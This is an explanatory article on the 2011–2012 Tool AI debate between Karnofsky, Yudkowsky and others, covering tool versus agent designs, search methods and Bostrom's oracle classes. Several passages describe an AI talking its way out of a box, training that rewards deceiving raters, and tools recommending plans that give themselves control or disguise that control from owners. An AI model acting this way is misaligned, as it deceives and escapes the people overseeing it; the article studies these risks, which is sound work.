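# The 2012 Tool AI debate and the oracle, genie and sovereign distinction

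## The dispute over the Singularity Institute and the ideas it turned on

The Tool AI debate was an argument, mostly online in 2011 and 2012, about whether engineers could build a very capable AI that works out plans and displays them but never acts on them, and how much safer such a system would be. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell thought it was feasible and would be far safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian charity focused on the dangers of AI, replied that making and explaining the plan is the hard and dangerous part, whoever carries it out.

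### The people and the order of events

GiveWell studies charities and recommends a few to donors. In 2012 Karnofsky was its co-executive director. The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, relied on donations. It is abbreviated as SIAI in documents from 2011 and SI in those from 2012. Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher and Luke Muehlhauser its executive director. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype, was a donor and argued the institute's case to Karnofsky. Much of the debate's vocabulary came from Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong were writing about AI systems that only answer questions.

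The main events ran as follows:

- 10 May 2011: Karnofsky and Tallinn talk by phone. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, is also on the call. Emails follow from 12 May to 24 June.
- 11 May 2012: Karnofsky posts a long critique of the institute on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started.
- June 2012: Yudkowsky replies, on the tool argument alone.
- 10 July 2012: Muehlhauser replies to the critique as a whole.
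- 1 August 2012: Karnofsky sums up his view of the tool dispute in a comment.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which compares oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools.

Bostrom's classes predate Karnofsky's critique, so they did not originate as an answer to it, even though the book came out two years later. They appear in the correspondence that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, a year before the critique.

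On the phone, Karnofsky asked why a computer that can calculate the results of each possible action could not simply report them. He called such a machine "Oracle AI", a name already in use. Five days later he compared it to Google Maps, which proposes a route but leaves the driving to someone else, and the two men began calling the idea "Google Maps AGI". On 25 May, Tallinn passed on a classification from what he called Bostrom's "upcoming book": oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. He used it to ask whether Google Maps AGI would not have to contain a full oracle, and whether a simple main loop would not turn it into a genie or a sovereign.

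Karnofsky replied the next day that he had been thinking of Google Maps AGI as a form of oracle. Tallinn's 2011 list did not include tools. A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) called the tool "importantly different" from Oracle AI, because the discussions of oracles he had seen assumed a hostile agent "trapped in a box". His tool therefore began as a kind of oracle and became a separate category only later.

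### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. A chess program that can beat any grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it cannot do other tasks, such as planning a dinner. People in the debate often meant something stronger than AGI. Karnofsky described a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way", and Tallinn settled on one that outdoes the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming. They needed a definition because Karnofsky had imagined a machine that could design superweapons and cure every disease but could not improve its own method of prediction. Tallinn objected that this was still a narrow AI, strong in some fields and weak in others. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that evolution had shaped the human method by trial and error over millions of years.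 He thought even a far greater intelligence might find it hard to improve on that method without trials of its own.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome and carries them out itself. A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example, since it selects the next patch of floor and drives there.

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number. Someone looking for a flat uses a crude one when she awards points for rent, size and the walk to work, then takes the flat with the highest total. An engineer may build a system to make such a number as large as possible, and Karnofsky understood the institute to expect an AGI to work this way. He also cautioned that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions after the fact, so a function may describe what a program does without being what the program uses to choose its actions.

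Search means generating candidate answers or plans and keeping those that score best. Packing a car boot is a search: one tries an arrangement, looks at what is still on the pavement, and tries another. Few problems are small enough to try everything. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) pointed out that Google Maps does not check every possible route, and said that to design such a program he would start with a standard technique called A* (pronounced "A star"). For each junction *n* that the program has reached, A* adds the cost of the road so far, *g(n)*, to an estimate of the cost still to come, *h(n)*:

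*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

The program always continues from the junction with the smallest total. If the estimate is never too high (a straight-line distance cannot be longer than the road), the program finds the shortest route. On a large map this may take too long, so the programmer can multiply the estimate, *h(n)*, by a weight *w* greater than 1. This makes the program favour junctions that seem closer to the destination. It usually finishes sooner, but the route may be up to *w* times as long as the shortest one.

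In his emails, Karnofsky sketched a program that scores every possible action and reports the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky objected that the answer would depend on the search method as well as the scoring. No program could score every possible action for a problem as open as "cure this disease", so it would have to find a good plan by some shortcut, and the shortcut would help determine which plan it found.

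Friendly AI was the institute's name for AI whose goals are good for people, and for the theory of how to build it. The difficulty is that a machine may lack the knowledge people use to interpret instructions. A sensible babysitter told to keep the children quiet reads them a story, but a machine without her knowledge might give them sleeping pills. Yudkowsky described a Friendly AI specialist's job as reading a mathematical design and seeing what it would do in the real world. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal specification of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Someone who works through the equations as well as the English text around them sees that AIXI would try to gain control of the channel that delivers its reward.

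Boxing means isolating an AI from the world with physical or software barriers. It makes sense only if the AI might try to escape. Karnofsky held that a tool has no motivations of any kind and so does not need to be boxed.

### Whether the institute deserved donations

The theoretical debate arose because people kept asking GiveWell whether to donate to the institute. Karnofsky gave a first answer in GiveWell's June 2010 blog post *Singularity Summit*. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

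Supporters often replied that with human survival at stake, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. In the comments, Karnofsky said that low odds alone did not bother him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which equals one expected death, if he had good reason to trust the figures. But he refused to donate just because a story had huge hypothetical stakes when he could not estimate its probability, a trap philosophers call "Pascal's mugging".

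Karnofsky also tried to find out how the institute would use more money. His interview notes (Karnofsky 2011) list among its activities a plan by its president, Michael Vassar, for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on popular topics such as diet, a project not closely related to AI. According to a January 2012 comment on the GiveWell post, the staff had at first implied that they had no room for more funding, and had since said that they did, without specifying how they would use it.

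Karnofsky gave his full answer in the critique of May 2012. GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and he thought that, given its finances, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. He had three objections to the institute's reasoning, and the tool argument was the second. The first was that even an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of its safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. The third was that the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant.

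The tool argument especially weakened the case for donating to the Singularity Institute. If ordinary software development produces tools, and tools are much safer than agents, then an organisation that encourages people to build agents, even Friendly ones, adds to the danger it was founded to reduce. Karnofsky drew that conclusion, though he thought the institute's work was far more likely to have no effect either way.

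Karnofsky's remaining complaints concerned the organisation itself. In 2009, when its whole budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. It had few impressive endorsements and, in his view, had not set goals that would show whether it was any good. Muehlhauser read a draft before publication and conceded much of this. In the comments under the post, he wrote that the recent improvements, such as a donor database and proper bookkeeping, came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that many of them had not been held up by a lack of money. He thought Karnofsky was mistaken about tool AI, but agreed that the institute had never written a clear answer to the point.

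Yudkowsky replied that he would recruit mostly the same kind of team to build a safe planning machine that never acted as he would to build an agent, because both need a model of the world and some way of finding the user inside that model. In his view the skills would transfer, just as someone who can optimise sales for an orange company can do it for a banana company. If he was right, donors were paying for skills that would be useful for either design.

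Yudkowsky also rejected the charge that the institute had neglected tool AI. He said that many respected people had offered obvious solutions to the dangers of AI, all of them different. His examples included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wanted to merge humans with machines, and the leading AI textbook, which spent three and a half pages on the subject without mentioning tools. A commenter under his reply countered that two prominent researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did think tool AI was the most likely outcome. Yudkowsky's list is a fair defence against the accusation that only carelessness could explain the institute's silence, but it does not show whether tools are safer, and he did not claim that it did.

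Yudkowsky's one complaint about his own side was that Tallinn had let Karnofsky assume that Friendly AI research would be worthless if the first AGI resembled Google Maps. This is slightly unfair to Tallinn. In the emails, Tallinn argued that the institute's work would make it more likely that careful people built such an AGI, and that its safety techniques would help them. He granted that the work would probably not apply, but only if Google Maps AGI almost certainly came first, had no side effects, and was very unlikely to be used to create another type of AGI.

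He put the chance of all that below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% after weighing the other evidence. He thought Karnofsky put it at 99% or more, barring wars, asteroids and similar disruptions. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He mainly expected that people working with narrower AI would overtake the institute's research before anyone built an AGI. Each man thought the other's forecast needed too many doubtful things to be true at once, and neither could settle the question. Tallinn had also compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei raised a different doubt on the call, saying that the notions of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

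Karnofsky had promised in the critique to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and the two sides kept talking after 2012. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion between Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013. Yudkowsky said that his next job was to write up the unsolved problems of Friendly AI, and that speed mattered enough to post a first draft on Facebook.

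## What Karnofsky meant by a tool

### The two steps

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky defined a tool as a program that follows two instructions. An agent also follows two, and the first is the same for both.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Compute which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given the existing data *D* | The same |
| Step 2 | Summarise the result for the user: what *A* is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score highly | Carry out *A* |

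*P* is whatever the user wants to maximise, and *D* is the information the machine has when it starts. The word "maximise" in step 1 can mislead, because the tool only finds the action that would make *P* largest and does nothing to increase *P*. Similarly, a surveyor can work out where a dam would flood the most land without building it.

Suppose a driver asks for the fastest way to the airport, and the program knows three routes that take 30, 34 and 41 minutes. Let *P* be the negative of the travel time, so that the fastest route scores highest. Step 1 then picks the 30-minute route. As a tool, the program draws that route on a map, lists the other two beside it and stops. The driver sees that the route crosses a bridge she knows closed this morning, so she takes the 34-minute route instead. As an agent, the program controls the car and starts driving the 30-minute route toward the closed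 bridge.

The arithmetic, the data and the mistake are the same in both cases. The display gave the driver a chance to catch the mistake before it did any harm, but only because she had heard something about the bridge that wasn't in the program's data. Otherwise, she would have driven to the bridge herself.

People who write about AI products now make much the same distinction. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts generative AI, which can write a travel itinerary, with agentic AI, which can also make the bookings and check them against the traveller's other plans. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) distinguishes agents from conversational assistants by their ability to change the state of other systems. This ability also makes agents riskier, because an error spreads into records, workflows and later decisions.

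### The pseudocode

Karnofsky had already written the idea as code in his emails to Tallinn. His version of 13 May 2011 had two lines: one predicted the result of a hypothetical action, and the other printed the prediction. Five days later he sent a longer one, which Karnofsky and Tallinn published with the rest of their correspondence. In plain words it runs like this:

```
1  rule = build a utility function from the user's request
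2  for each action in the list of possible actions:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      score = rule(outcome)
5      if score is the highest so far, keep the action and its score
6  report the action kept
```

Line 1 turns the request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed this step would interpret what the speaker wanted about as well as a person would. For the driver, the rule is "minus the number of minutes". Line 2 goes through a fixed list of actions, and line 3 predicts each one's outcome from a fixed body of data larger than any human could process. Line 4 scores each predicted outcome.

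Line 5 stores the highest-scoring action found so far. If the program evaluates the 34-minute route first, it stores that route with a score of −34. It then replaces that route with the 30-minute one, because −30 is higher, and rejects the 41-minute one. Line 6 opens a display like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

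The code differs from the later 2012 definition in one detail. It stores only the highest-scoring action, whereas step 2 of the definition also shows other actions with high scores. A program that fits the definition would have to store those too, and the driver needed one of them.

Karnofsky said that a tool has no utility function driving it. The program does contain a utility function, in line 1, but uses it to rank outcomes for a single request, and no line tells the program to bring the best one about. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong discussion of the argument, compared a tool to a function that takes a list of values and returns the position of the largest. The user supplies new values each time and decides what to do with the answer.

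Karnofsky thought that only the prediction in line 3 had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected engineers to work out how humans make predictions and run the same method on better hardware. Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, listed four parts that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, choosing a plan without trying every action, and explaining the plan to the user. Road navigation makes all four look easier than they are, because the goal is measured in minutes, the model of the world is a road map, and a driver can understand a route at a glance.

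In the comments under that reply, Karnofsky tried to make the proposal more precise by applying it to AIXI, Hutter's formal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy and print it using a fixed routine that isn't driven by a utility function. The program would answer questions about the policy's effects but contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry the policy out by other means, and automate more only after repeated success.

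Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can maximise only a function of its own sensory input, so nobody can give it a goal in the outside world, such as curing a patient. He added that AIXI's internal models need not be in a form people could read. He acknowledged that this objection is specific to AIXI, but it shows how much the phrase "parameter *P*" leaves unspecified.

### The case for tools, premise by premise

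Karnofsky's argument has three premises:

- A program can list and score actions without executing any of them.
- Nearly all existing software can run as a tool, and usually does.
- A program with no overall aim has no reason to deceive its user.

Karnofsky drew two conclusions. The first was that a tool should be the "default picture" of how AGI will work, because software can separate scoring actions from executing them and normally does. The second was that a tool would be far safer than an agent, because it neither acts nor has a motive to deceive. One can accept either conclusion without the other. For example, tools might be safer even if nobody builds them.

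Karnofsky made two claims about separating scoring from execution. The weaker claim is that wherever programmers can isolate the scoring step, they can have the program display the result instead of executing the action. This is close to true by definition. The stronger claim is that intelligence inherently works by considering and scoring actions before executing any, and he said he was not highly confident of it.

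He also challenged the institute to name a path to AGI on which people could design the system's utility function by hand but could not have the system report its chosen actions instead of carrying them out. He said that a black-box copy of a human mind might have no tool mode, but that Friendliness theory could not be applied to it either.

Current systems support the cautious claim. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) combined with an execution loop that can observe, plan, call other software and check the outcome. Without the loop, the model still produces text, but nothing acts on it.

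The bold claim fits less well. *Agentic Software* (2026) reduces the loop to two lines:

*aₜ ← M(sₜ, memory)*

*sₜ₊₁ ← exec(aₜ)*

Here the model *M* uses the current state *sₜ* and its memory to select an action *aₜ*. Executing that action produces a new state, *sₜ₊₁*, from which the model selects the next action. The first action can come before there is a finished plan to score.

A programmer could still pause the loop before each execution and show the action to a person. But that person might see only a command to open a file, without the likely outcomes and alternatives that Karnofsky's report would include. The strict order also sacrifices performance. *Agentic Software* cites earlier work in which mixing reasoning with actions substantially improved results.

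Planning has become harder to isolate. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes how decisions about when and how to use other software are moving out of hand-built pipelines and into the model's parameters. Engineers can still block the resulting commands before they reach the outside world. But they can no longer count on finding a separate, readable planning stage, and Karnofsky wanted users to be able to inspect the reasoning as well as withhold the action.

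Karnofsky supported his premise about existing software with the examples of Google Search, Apple's assistant Siri, the chess program Rybka and IBM's Watson, which had played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* as an agent but could just as well display its top answers with a score for each. Yudkowsky gave many counterexamples. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people usually leave the human out because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

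Software can run as a tool, even though these cases refute the claim that it usually does. Someone could make a trading program print its orders instead of placing them, though prices would move before anyone could read the orders. In the emails, Karnofsky had said that software behaves like Google Maps "until and unless humans decide to hook it up to an acting agent". That exception makes his description fit almost any program. The history of software therefore shows that people can build tools, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will choose to.

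Language models at first seemed to support the forecast. In 2023, Windows on Theory's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* argued that GPT models might be more intelligent than humans yet lack agency, because nearly all the computing power used on them went into learning to continue a text. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a LessWrong post from the same spring, credited Karnofsky with a fairly concrete prediction. The agents of 2026 run models of this kind in an execution loop, so the forecast described early language models better than the systems people later built with them.

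The premise about deception is the most important for safety. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. He ruled out only intentional deception. Neither step in his design, alone or combined with the other, is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he called it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something. This argument is persuasive if programmers write the report step as fixed code that prints whatever step 1 found.

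The case for tool AI is much less persuasive if developers train the system on people's ratings of its answers. Karnofsky himself explained why in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. Suppose a trainer asks 100 questions and is wrong about five of them. A system that always answers truthfully gets 95 good ratings, while one that gives whatever answer the trainer will believe gets 100. Training therefore favours deception, even though the system only answers questions and nobody intended it to deceive.

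Karnofsky also no longer thought that the argument depended on machines wanting things. The chess computer Deep Blue aims for checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that lead there, which requires no desires. He now works at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists projects he would like to see, including training deceptive models to study deception and learn to detect it.

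Karnofsky had already revised his view of whether tools were feasible. In 2012 he had suspected that the tool–agent distinction explained why so few experts worried about AI, but he withdrew this guess in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). In a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he added that he had not seen any AI researcher use an argument like his, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all.

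Karnofsky had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and thought it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning both seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He did not give up on tools, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

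### Two kinds of oracle that Karnofsky rejected

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from two versions of an AI that only answers questions. One is a hostile AI in a box, with a utility function that conflicts with human interests. Its keepers try to force useful answers out of it, and safety depends on preventing its escape. People who pictured this version were interested in the AI-Box Experiment, in which Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI and tried to talk another person into letting him out.

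The other is an AI whose utility function makes it "wish" to answer questions helpfully. It doesn't need to be confined, but someone has to specify what a helpful answer is, and Karnofsky thought this was probably as hard as designing a Friendly utility function. A small error in the specification could make the AI pursue something other than helpfulness.

The tool was supposed to avoid both problems by having no goal to contain or to get right. Whether it avoids them depends on the premise about deception. A tool with a fixed report step differs from both oracles. But a tool that engineers train to produce answers that users rate as helpful comes close to the AI that "wishes" to answer well.

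Karnofsky complained that the institute had not considered his version of tool AI in its literature. He cited a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which dismissed question-answering AI by referring to work that, as he read it, assumed an agent in a box. He also cited a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro that defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. This was a fair complaint, because that definition already assumes an agent and so cannot be used to show that an AGI must be one.

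### Self-improvement and data collection

Many people told Karnofsky that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims. He wrote that the idea of self-improving software had not led to many "explosions" so far, and that a tool could take part in self-improvement without becoming an agent. The process could end after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and yield a new tool. He also thought that any program able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be useful enough to run as a strong tool.

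He gave a further reason in his emails. A chess program can learn by trial and error because programmers can simulate chess perfectly. He thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the real world to learn general intelligence in the same way. Without one, its designers would first have to understand intelligence well enough to tell the program which changes were improvements, and by then they could build the AGI themselves.

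Later developments have undermined this reasoning. Engineers trained language models to continue text, without a simulated world or a theory of intelligence, and the models acquired broad abilities that their makers still only partly understand.

Tallinn expected an AGI to find improvements quickly. He argued that human thinking is unlikely to be the best possible, because it evolved recently and evolution selected for the survival of genes rather than for good reasoning. A mind unlike ours might see easy gains that we miss. He also expected developers, always short of good programmers, to have the machine work on its own code. Karnofsky answered that they would do so only in clearly safe ways, such as asking it for suggestions and then considering them. That keeps people in the process, but as in the route example, their approval helps only as far as they can judge the suggestions.

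Another objection was that a tool must collect data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that his definition already dealt with this, because the tool takes *D* as given. If it needs more data, it can explain what to collect and why. The route planner might report that its information about the bridge is a day old and suggest that the driver phone the highway office. Karnofsky would allow a few simple, safe actions chosen in advance, such as a Google query. He added that people could drop particular reviews of the tool's proposals once experience had shown that those reviews were unnecessary.

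This is a sensible way to introduce automation, but it weakens the distinction between tool and agent that it was meant to protect. Each time people stop reviewing the collection of a certain kind of data, the program gathers that data on its own, and to that extent it has become an agent. Karnofsky's answer therefore supports a gradual transition from tool to agent, domain by domain, more than a permanent separation.

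### Tallinn's dilemma

On 26 May 2011, Tallinn followed up his questions by arguing to Karnofsky that Google Maps AGI had to be either a narrow AI or an oracle in disguise. A narrow AI would be safe only because it fell well below human level in some crucial respect, such as programming or predicting people. An oracle would seem safe only because the two of them kept imagining it at work on narrow problems.

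Tallinn concluded from Karnofsky's answers that the machine was narrow, mainly because Karnofsky doubted it could improve its own algorithm. In June Tallinn added that a machine worse than people at programming could not predict what a particular programmer would do, so it would be a poor guide to a world full of intelligent agents.

On 15 June, Karnofsky denied that the machine had to be narrow. He repeated that the human method of prediction might be too hard for any intelligence to improve on, and added that precise predictions about individual humans might be impossible. He noted that people are far cleverer than insects but still cannot predict exactly what a given insect will do next. Even if he was wrong about both, he argued, the owner of a machine that could rewrite itself could choose not to let it.

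Tallinn accepted the correction, and from 21 June he treated Google Maps AGI as a full AGI, able to program itself. This answered the objection that it was safe only because it was weak. The objection that it was an oracle in disguise remained, but Karnofsky had already called his machine a form of oracle, so the label alone was no argument against him. The remaining question was whether an oracle that was a full AGI would be safe.

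Tallinn thought that he and Karnofsky were using the prediction function as "a rug" and sweeping every potential problem under it. They had defined the whole machine as an AGI, so the word "predict" covered everything that might be dangerous about one. Karnofsky thought prediction was only a calculation. To compare several actions, a computer must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do, and he could not see how working through a formula would let it interfere with the world.

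Karnofsky was right that predicting an action does not require performing it. But a machine powerful enough to make such predictions might still do other things while computing them. The pseudocode could not settle whether it would, because it named the prediction function without describing how it worked.

### A tool in the wrong hands

Karnofsky thought a tool could be dangerous. As early as 13 May 2011 he called Google Maps AGI "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve any user's aims, good or bad. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about someone connecting it to a program with a foolish goal. On 18 May he repeated that it would be dangerous with a greedy or malicious user, but he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning one, particularly one who let other people impose checks and balances.

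Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools versus agents* illustrates the limit. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool displays both and a decent user picks the second. But a murderous user can also read both plans, and a good report step will have explained the first one clearly.

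Tallinn agreed about malicious users and added that a well-meaning one could also cause a disaster by asking an ambiguous question. Karnofsky thought this much less likely with a machine that only reported a plan, since the user could read it, add constraints and ask again. He worried more about speed, and wrote that the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such a machine would probably win, because it could design superweapons before anyone else had a rival machine.

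He took this as a further reason to doubt the value of Friendliness research, since people bent on seizing power would not use it. That may be true, but it also limits his case for tools. Tools might prevent a machine from causing a disaster its user never wanted, but the user could still cause one on purpose.

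## Whether the danger lies in making the plan or in carrying it out

Karnofsky's tool and his agent both begin by working out which action would score best. He located most of the danger in the second step, where an agent carries out that action and a tool only displays it. Yudkowsky's reply of June 2012 is mainly about the first step. He argued that a program able to find better plans than any human would be hard to build safely, even if it only printed them. Armstrong and Bostrom developed the point over the next two years, and Yudkowsky put it more bluntly in 2021.

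### How the search method affects the plan

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky used route-finding to show that when a program takes shortcuts in its search, its answer depends on how it searches as well as on its scoring rule.

The driver's trip to the airport can show how. Suppose the 30-minute route passes a junction called North after 10 minutes, and the 34-minute route passes one called South after 24 minutes. The program estimates that the airport is at least 18 minutes from North and at least 8 minutes from South. The true figures are 20 and 10, so neither estimate is too high. A* adds the time so far to the estimate, and weighted A* multiplies the estimate first, here by 2:

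| Junction | Time so far | Estimated time left | Total in A* | Total in weighted A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| South | 24 | 8 | 32 | 40 |

A* continues from North, because 28 is the smaller total, and reaches the airport after 30 minutes. It then stops, since no route through South can take less than 32 minutes. Weighted A* continues from South, because 40 is less than 46, and reaches the airport after 34 minutes. Since 34 is less than North's 46, it stops there and prints the slower route.

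Both programs had the same goal, map and estimates, and either could have given the exact length of any route it examined. They differed only in a setting that the programmer chose in order to save computing time. With a weight of 2, the programmer knows that the route will never take more than twice as long as the best one. Nobody has such a guarantee for a request like "cure this disease", so someone who had read and approved the scoring rule would still not know what sort of plan to expect.

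Yudkowsky was right about this, whether or not the program acts on its answer, but his point shows only that the plan is hard to predict. Such a plan may still be harmless, like a route that takes four minutes too long. The argument also needs a reason to think that a powerful search would tend to find harmful plans, and Armstrong and Bostrom tried to supply one.

### What a superhuman planner would have to be able to do

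Yudkowsky doubted that a faster copy of the human method of prediction would be enough, and gave the Rubik's Cube as a counterexample. Anyone can check a solution by making the moves and counting them, but short solutions are hard to find. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position.

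No one can find 20-move solutions by thinking in the ordinary way. Researchers found them by studying the puzzle's structure and then writing code that used a better method than their own. A machine meant to beat humanity's best efforts on such problems would likewise have to do original research in computer science and write its own programs. Yudkowsky had not yet considered what it would take to design a nanomachine or out-strategise any human.

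Yudkowsky called the planner and the three other unexplained parts of Karnofsky's design "magical", his technical term for a part whose workings nobody has described. The Rubik's Cube example shows how much the word "planner" can cover. He granted that people solved the cube without rewriting their own brains, so the example does not show that a tool would have to modify itself.

A program that writes and runs other programs is already acting inside its computer before it has anything to report, which complicates the idea that a tool only computes. Whether those actions can affect the outside world depends on how its operators have confined it, and Karnofsky had thought that a tool would not need confining.

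Yudkowsky also objected to describing the design in everyday language. Mathematically, the machine has an input from a webcam, an output to a monitor and a criterion that covers some combination of the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. An engineer who wants it to "just make suggestions" must translate that phrase into part of the criterion. Until then, Yudkowsky wrote, the instruction is "in the end, just more English". He offered to show a neutral judge how any sufficiently precise version would go wrong.

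That is a challenge, and it proves nothing until someone submits a design. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion, but had not made much progress in stating it precisely. Karnofsky's case depended on that gain being large, and neither of them had a way to measure it.

### Armstrong's tool that recommends an agent

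Armstrong's 2012 post *Tools versus agents* discusses which plans would rank highest. His example of a plan that would suit an agent but not a tool is to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on. An agent could simply start, but people following a disguised version would become suspicious after the second death and stop, so the plan would fail. Armstrong concluded that a tool would recommend only plans that people could not stop once they had begun, or would not want to stop until it was too late.

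This conclusion depends on what the program scores. Armstrong's tool predicts what will happen after it prints a plan, including how readers will react. Karnofsky's pseudocode predicts the outcome of the action itself. It might well rank the list of murders first, but the user would see a list of murders and refuse. A commenter under the post drew the same distinction, saying that a tool only reports which plans would score highly and does not try to produce whatever output will lead to a high score.

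This objection doesn't defeat Armstrong's other argument. The people who ask for a plan have a superintelligent AI as well as money, staff and equipment. A good plan makes full use of the available resources, so the best plans will tend to use the AI. Armstrong made only this argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), a short post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey. He wrote that, for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could produce is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

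This requires no desire on the program's part, despite the title, as an example with invented numbers shows. A factory owner asks for the plan that will raise output most over the next year, and the program scores each plan by its predicted percentage rise. Under plan A, the managers make ten changes to the plant, and output rises by 9%. Under plan B, the software runs the plant. It makes the same ten changes and also adjusts the machines every minute, which adds another 19 percentage points, for a total of 28%.

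The program scores plan A at 9 and keeps it. It then scores plan B at 28, keeps that instead, and prints it. The program has not carried out either plan, and it has no preference for running a factory. Plan B ranks first because constant adjustment would raise output, which is what the owner asked for.

The owner could tell the program to leave out any plan that puts the software in charge. The program might then print plan C, in which the software shows new instructions on a screen every minute and the staff follow them. Plan C might score 26 if people are a little slower than a direct connection. Armstrong also foresaw that a plan could have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would effectively make it an agent.

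Alternatively, the owner could subtract points for loss of human control. A penalty of 20 would bring plan B down to 8 and put plan A first. But the program would need a definition of control that also covered plan C, where the penalty would have to exceed 17. The owner would have to write into the scoring rule a judgment that Karnofsky had expected people to make when they read the report.

Counting the owner's reaction in the score does not solve the problem either. Suppose the owner has a 90% chance of accepting plan A and a 20% chance of accepting plan B. Their expected gains are 8.1 and 5.6, so plan A wins. But a version of plan B that describes the control software as a maintenance package might have a 70% chance of acceptance, which would raise its expected gain to 19.6 and make it the winner. Taking acceptance into account therefore rewards misleading the owner, whereas the scoring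 in Karnofsky's original program did not.

Commenters under the 2014 post argued more simply that someone who tells a tool to do a finite task and then stop should not expect it to create an agent, because the agent would not stop. One commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that the instruction to stop applies to the program's own calculation, so a tool can stop as instructed after suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent.

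His answer is correct, but it does not show how often this would happen. None of the routes Google Maps can suggest would give Google Maps more power. The factory program ranks plan B first only because its list of possible plans includes putting software in charge. Armstrong acknowledged this in the comments, where he said the claim was certainly true in a toy setup and the real question was how far it generalised.

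Plan B is not necessarily a bad plan either. Many factories already let software adjust their machines. The plan becomes dangerous if the scoring rule leaves out something important, such as wear on the equipment or the safety of the staff. Managers who make ten changes will usually notice if one is putting people at risk, but software that runs the plant to maximise output may keep making the same trade-off continuously. In 2012 Armstrong judged the tool "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much", and he preferred to work on oracles.

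### Bostrom's two places where trouble can start

In *Superintelligence* (pages 151 to 155, according to the EA Forum's entry on tool AI), Bostrom considered software that searches powerfully for anything that meets a criterion set by the user. He saw two places where trouble could start.

The first danger is that a search may find a solution that meets the criterion in a way the user did not intend and would not have wanted. If people then carry it out without understanding it, they cause the harm themselves.

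How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes in detail one of Bostrom's examples, an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Their software connected transistors at random, kept the arrangements whose output came closest to that signal, varied them and tested again. After many rounds, the process produced a steady wave almost indistinguishable from an ordinary oscillator's.

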